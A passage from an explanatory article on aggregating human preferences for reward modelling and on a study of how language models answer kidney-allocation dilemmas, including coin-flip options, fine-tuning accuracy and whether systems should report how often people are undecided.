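This happens because A and B differ only in detail, and 70% of raters prefer A. Fitting that preference requires a positive weight on detail, which also explains most of the lead that A and B have over C and D, so little is left for caution to explain. The unanimous preference for D over C barely affects the fit because the two are so similar. The result also violates the majority condition, since the 70% rank the replies A, B, D, C, and a weighted sum could have produced that ranking.

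Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both conditions. It counts how many rivals each option beats by majority, as Copeland's method does. It then considers only rankings that some set of weights could produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the options that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the most majority wins, then fills the remaining places in the same way. In the example, the resulting ranking is A, B, D, C. A computer can find the ranking in polynomial time by solving a series of small linear programs.

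The theorem shows that a violation is possible, but not that it does much harm. In this example C and D are almost identical and their rewards differ by only 0.006, so training would hardly favour either one. One careless rater among thousands is also enough to end unanimity. Many sets of weights can produce the same ranking of the replies that raters saw but rank new replies differently. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods.

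*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that accepts partial preferences and majority cycles, and reports that it produces fewer violations of both conditions than a linear Bradley-Terry model on synthetic and real data.

### What one answer per person leaves out

Datasets usually don't record which rater gave which answer, so developers cannot tell whether the people who preferred caution in one comparison also preferred it in the next. Ge and colleagues (2026) ask what one can learn about a population from such data. They describe each person by a list of weights, scaled to the same overall size for everyone.

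One forced comparison per person is enough to estimate the average weights and so find the option with the highest average utility, but it doesn't show how much people disagree. Suppose half of one population wants cautious replies, half wants the opposite, and nobody cares about length. In a second population, half want long replies, half want short ones, and nobody cares about caution. Every forced comparison splits both populations evenly, so the answers look the same for both. But a very cautious reply would upset half of the first population and nobody in the second.

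Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person reveal the entire distribution of weights, provided that the developer keeps each person's two answers together. One comparison is enough if people respond only when they have a strong preference. A question about caution would then get many responses from the first population and none from the second. The developer can learn from missing responses what a population does not care about, but cannot learn this from a single comparison if everyone has to answer.

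This is a mathematical argument for letting people decline to choose, but it depends on strong assumptions. Everyone must use the same threshold for a "strong" preference, and the developer must be able to write two replies that differ in any chosen way by an exact amount. As in other models with a single score, a person with powerful reasons on both sides also looks the same as one who doesn't care.

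### Language models as respondents

Researchers have also asked language models to make moral comparisons and compared their answers with people's. *Who Gets the Kidney?* cites earlier work that found the models overconfident or more decisive than people in dilemmas such as variants of the trolley problem. It tests nine models on comparisons from the kidney studies: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

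In the first test, the researchers gave each model 14 pairs of patients, and the model had to choose one patient from each pair. They repeated the series 60 times. The models mostly agreed with the human majority in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but not on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the patient with fewer dependents.

The models were also much more uniform than people. Human respondents chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers. Among the eight models with published figures, the share ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If many hospitals consulted one such model, preferences that people go against in about a sixth of their answers would become nearly fixed rules.

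A language model can answer consistently without having a settled preference. On the 28 pairs of patients that Freedman and colleagues had used, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking habits before age when they could see their earlier answers, but age before drinking habits when they could not. Without their earlier answers, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whichever patient the prompt called "Patient A" when the choice was between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same state of health. If the young patient had always been listed first, these answers would have looked like a firm preference for youth.

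The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The results are hard to interpret. On two of the 14 pairs, GPT-4o always chose one patient at a temperature of 1 and always chose the other at both 0 and 2. Several other models did the same. Randomness alone would not completely reverse a choice and then restore it, so something else may have differed between the runs.

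### Offering the models a coin

When the researchers added "flip a coin" as a third answer, the models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped most often, but far less than people did. At temperatures of 0 and 2, four of the models never flipped. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always flipped at a temperature of 2, but they also produced so much gibberish at that setting that these flips are weak evidence of indecision.

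The researchers then replaced the coin with four other answers:

- "Both patients deserve the kidney"
- "Neither patient deserves the kidney"
- "Both patients are too similar"
- "I need more information".

The first three match causes of indecision that McElfresh and colleagues had modelled. The models rarely chose any of the four, although the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so. These answers differ from a coin flip, which still gives somebody the kidney. A respondent could think that both patients deserve it and still have a clear preference between them.

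When the models could not see their earlier answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose to flip a coin on two of the pairs in which the patients differed only in drinking. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 always did so on one such pair. These models can therefore choose the coin flip, but on a given pair they chose it either every time or hardly ever, whereas people's answers to the same pair vary from person to person.

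### Fine-tuning on human answers

To see whether training would help, the researchers fine-tuned four smaller open models on answers from McElfresh and colleagues' larger experiment. They trained the models on 30 answers from each of 132 people (3,960 in total) and held out ten more from each for testing. The table shows how often the models predicted a person's answer correctly. The last two rows are for simple models fitted only to these data.

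| Model | Must choose: before | After | Can flip: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Small neural network | – | 77% | – | 67% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Fine-tuning clearly works, but the best language model only matches far smaller methods trained only on these answers. None of the four models flipped a coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards they flipped fairly often, but over 60% of their flips were on comparisons where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over 75% of the flips that people made.

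The researchers conclude that the models still do not express indecision in the appropriate cases, but these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose everyone flips a coin in a random 30% of their answers, the rate in McElfresh and colleagues' first experiment. A model that copied this behaviour perfectly would still make 70% of its flips where the person had decided, and would miss 70% of the person's flips. To test whether a model expresses indecision about the right patients, researchers would have to compare how often it flips with how often people do on similar pairs.

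The prompts also did not tell the models whose answer they were predicting, although some people in these experiments never flip a coin. Another test in the same study suggests that knowing who is answering improves predictions. A neural network fitted to 20 answers from one person predicted that person's other 20 answers with 76% accuracy, compared with 67% for the network fitted to everyone. The comparison is rough because the two networks were tested on different answers.

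Showing a language model the same 20 answers in its prompt did not work nearly as well. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 48% to 44%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 47% to 54%.

### Should a system be undecided or report that people are?

A model that reproduced human indecision perfectly would flip a coin as often as people do. That would be useful for simulating a survey but an odd way to advise a hospital. If two doctors asked about identical patients, one might get a firm recommendation and the other a coin flip, and neither could know that the difference was due to chance. A model trained to match how often people flip a coin also does not learn their reasons for flipping it, such as fairness.

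*Who Gets the Kidney?* proposes that systems show several plausible recommendations and how common each one is. For the pair of patients on which most people flipped a coin, a system could report how many people chose each patient and how many flipped. A doctor would learn much more from this than from "choose Patient A", and could take responsibility for the decision. The paper also proposes that systems be able to abstain, with a record that somebody can review.

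Reporting the frequencies is therefore the better default when a person makes the final decision. The system must estimate them accurately, which the fine-tuned models have not yet shown they can do, and the report should include people's reasons if the survey collected them. A system that must act alone needs a rule for undecided cases, such as a lottery or a default choice, and the public should be able to see that rule, which would be hidden if the system copied people's hesitation at random.

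A chatbot's reply can itself express indecision. A rater may firmly prefer an answer that lays out both sides to one that picks a patient, and reward training will then make the chatbot more noncommittal. Another rater may be torn about the patients but prefer a confident answer because it is more useful. In both cases the comparison records only which reply the rater preferred, so developers who want to know whether the rater could decide who should get the kidney have to ask separately.
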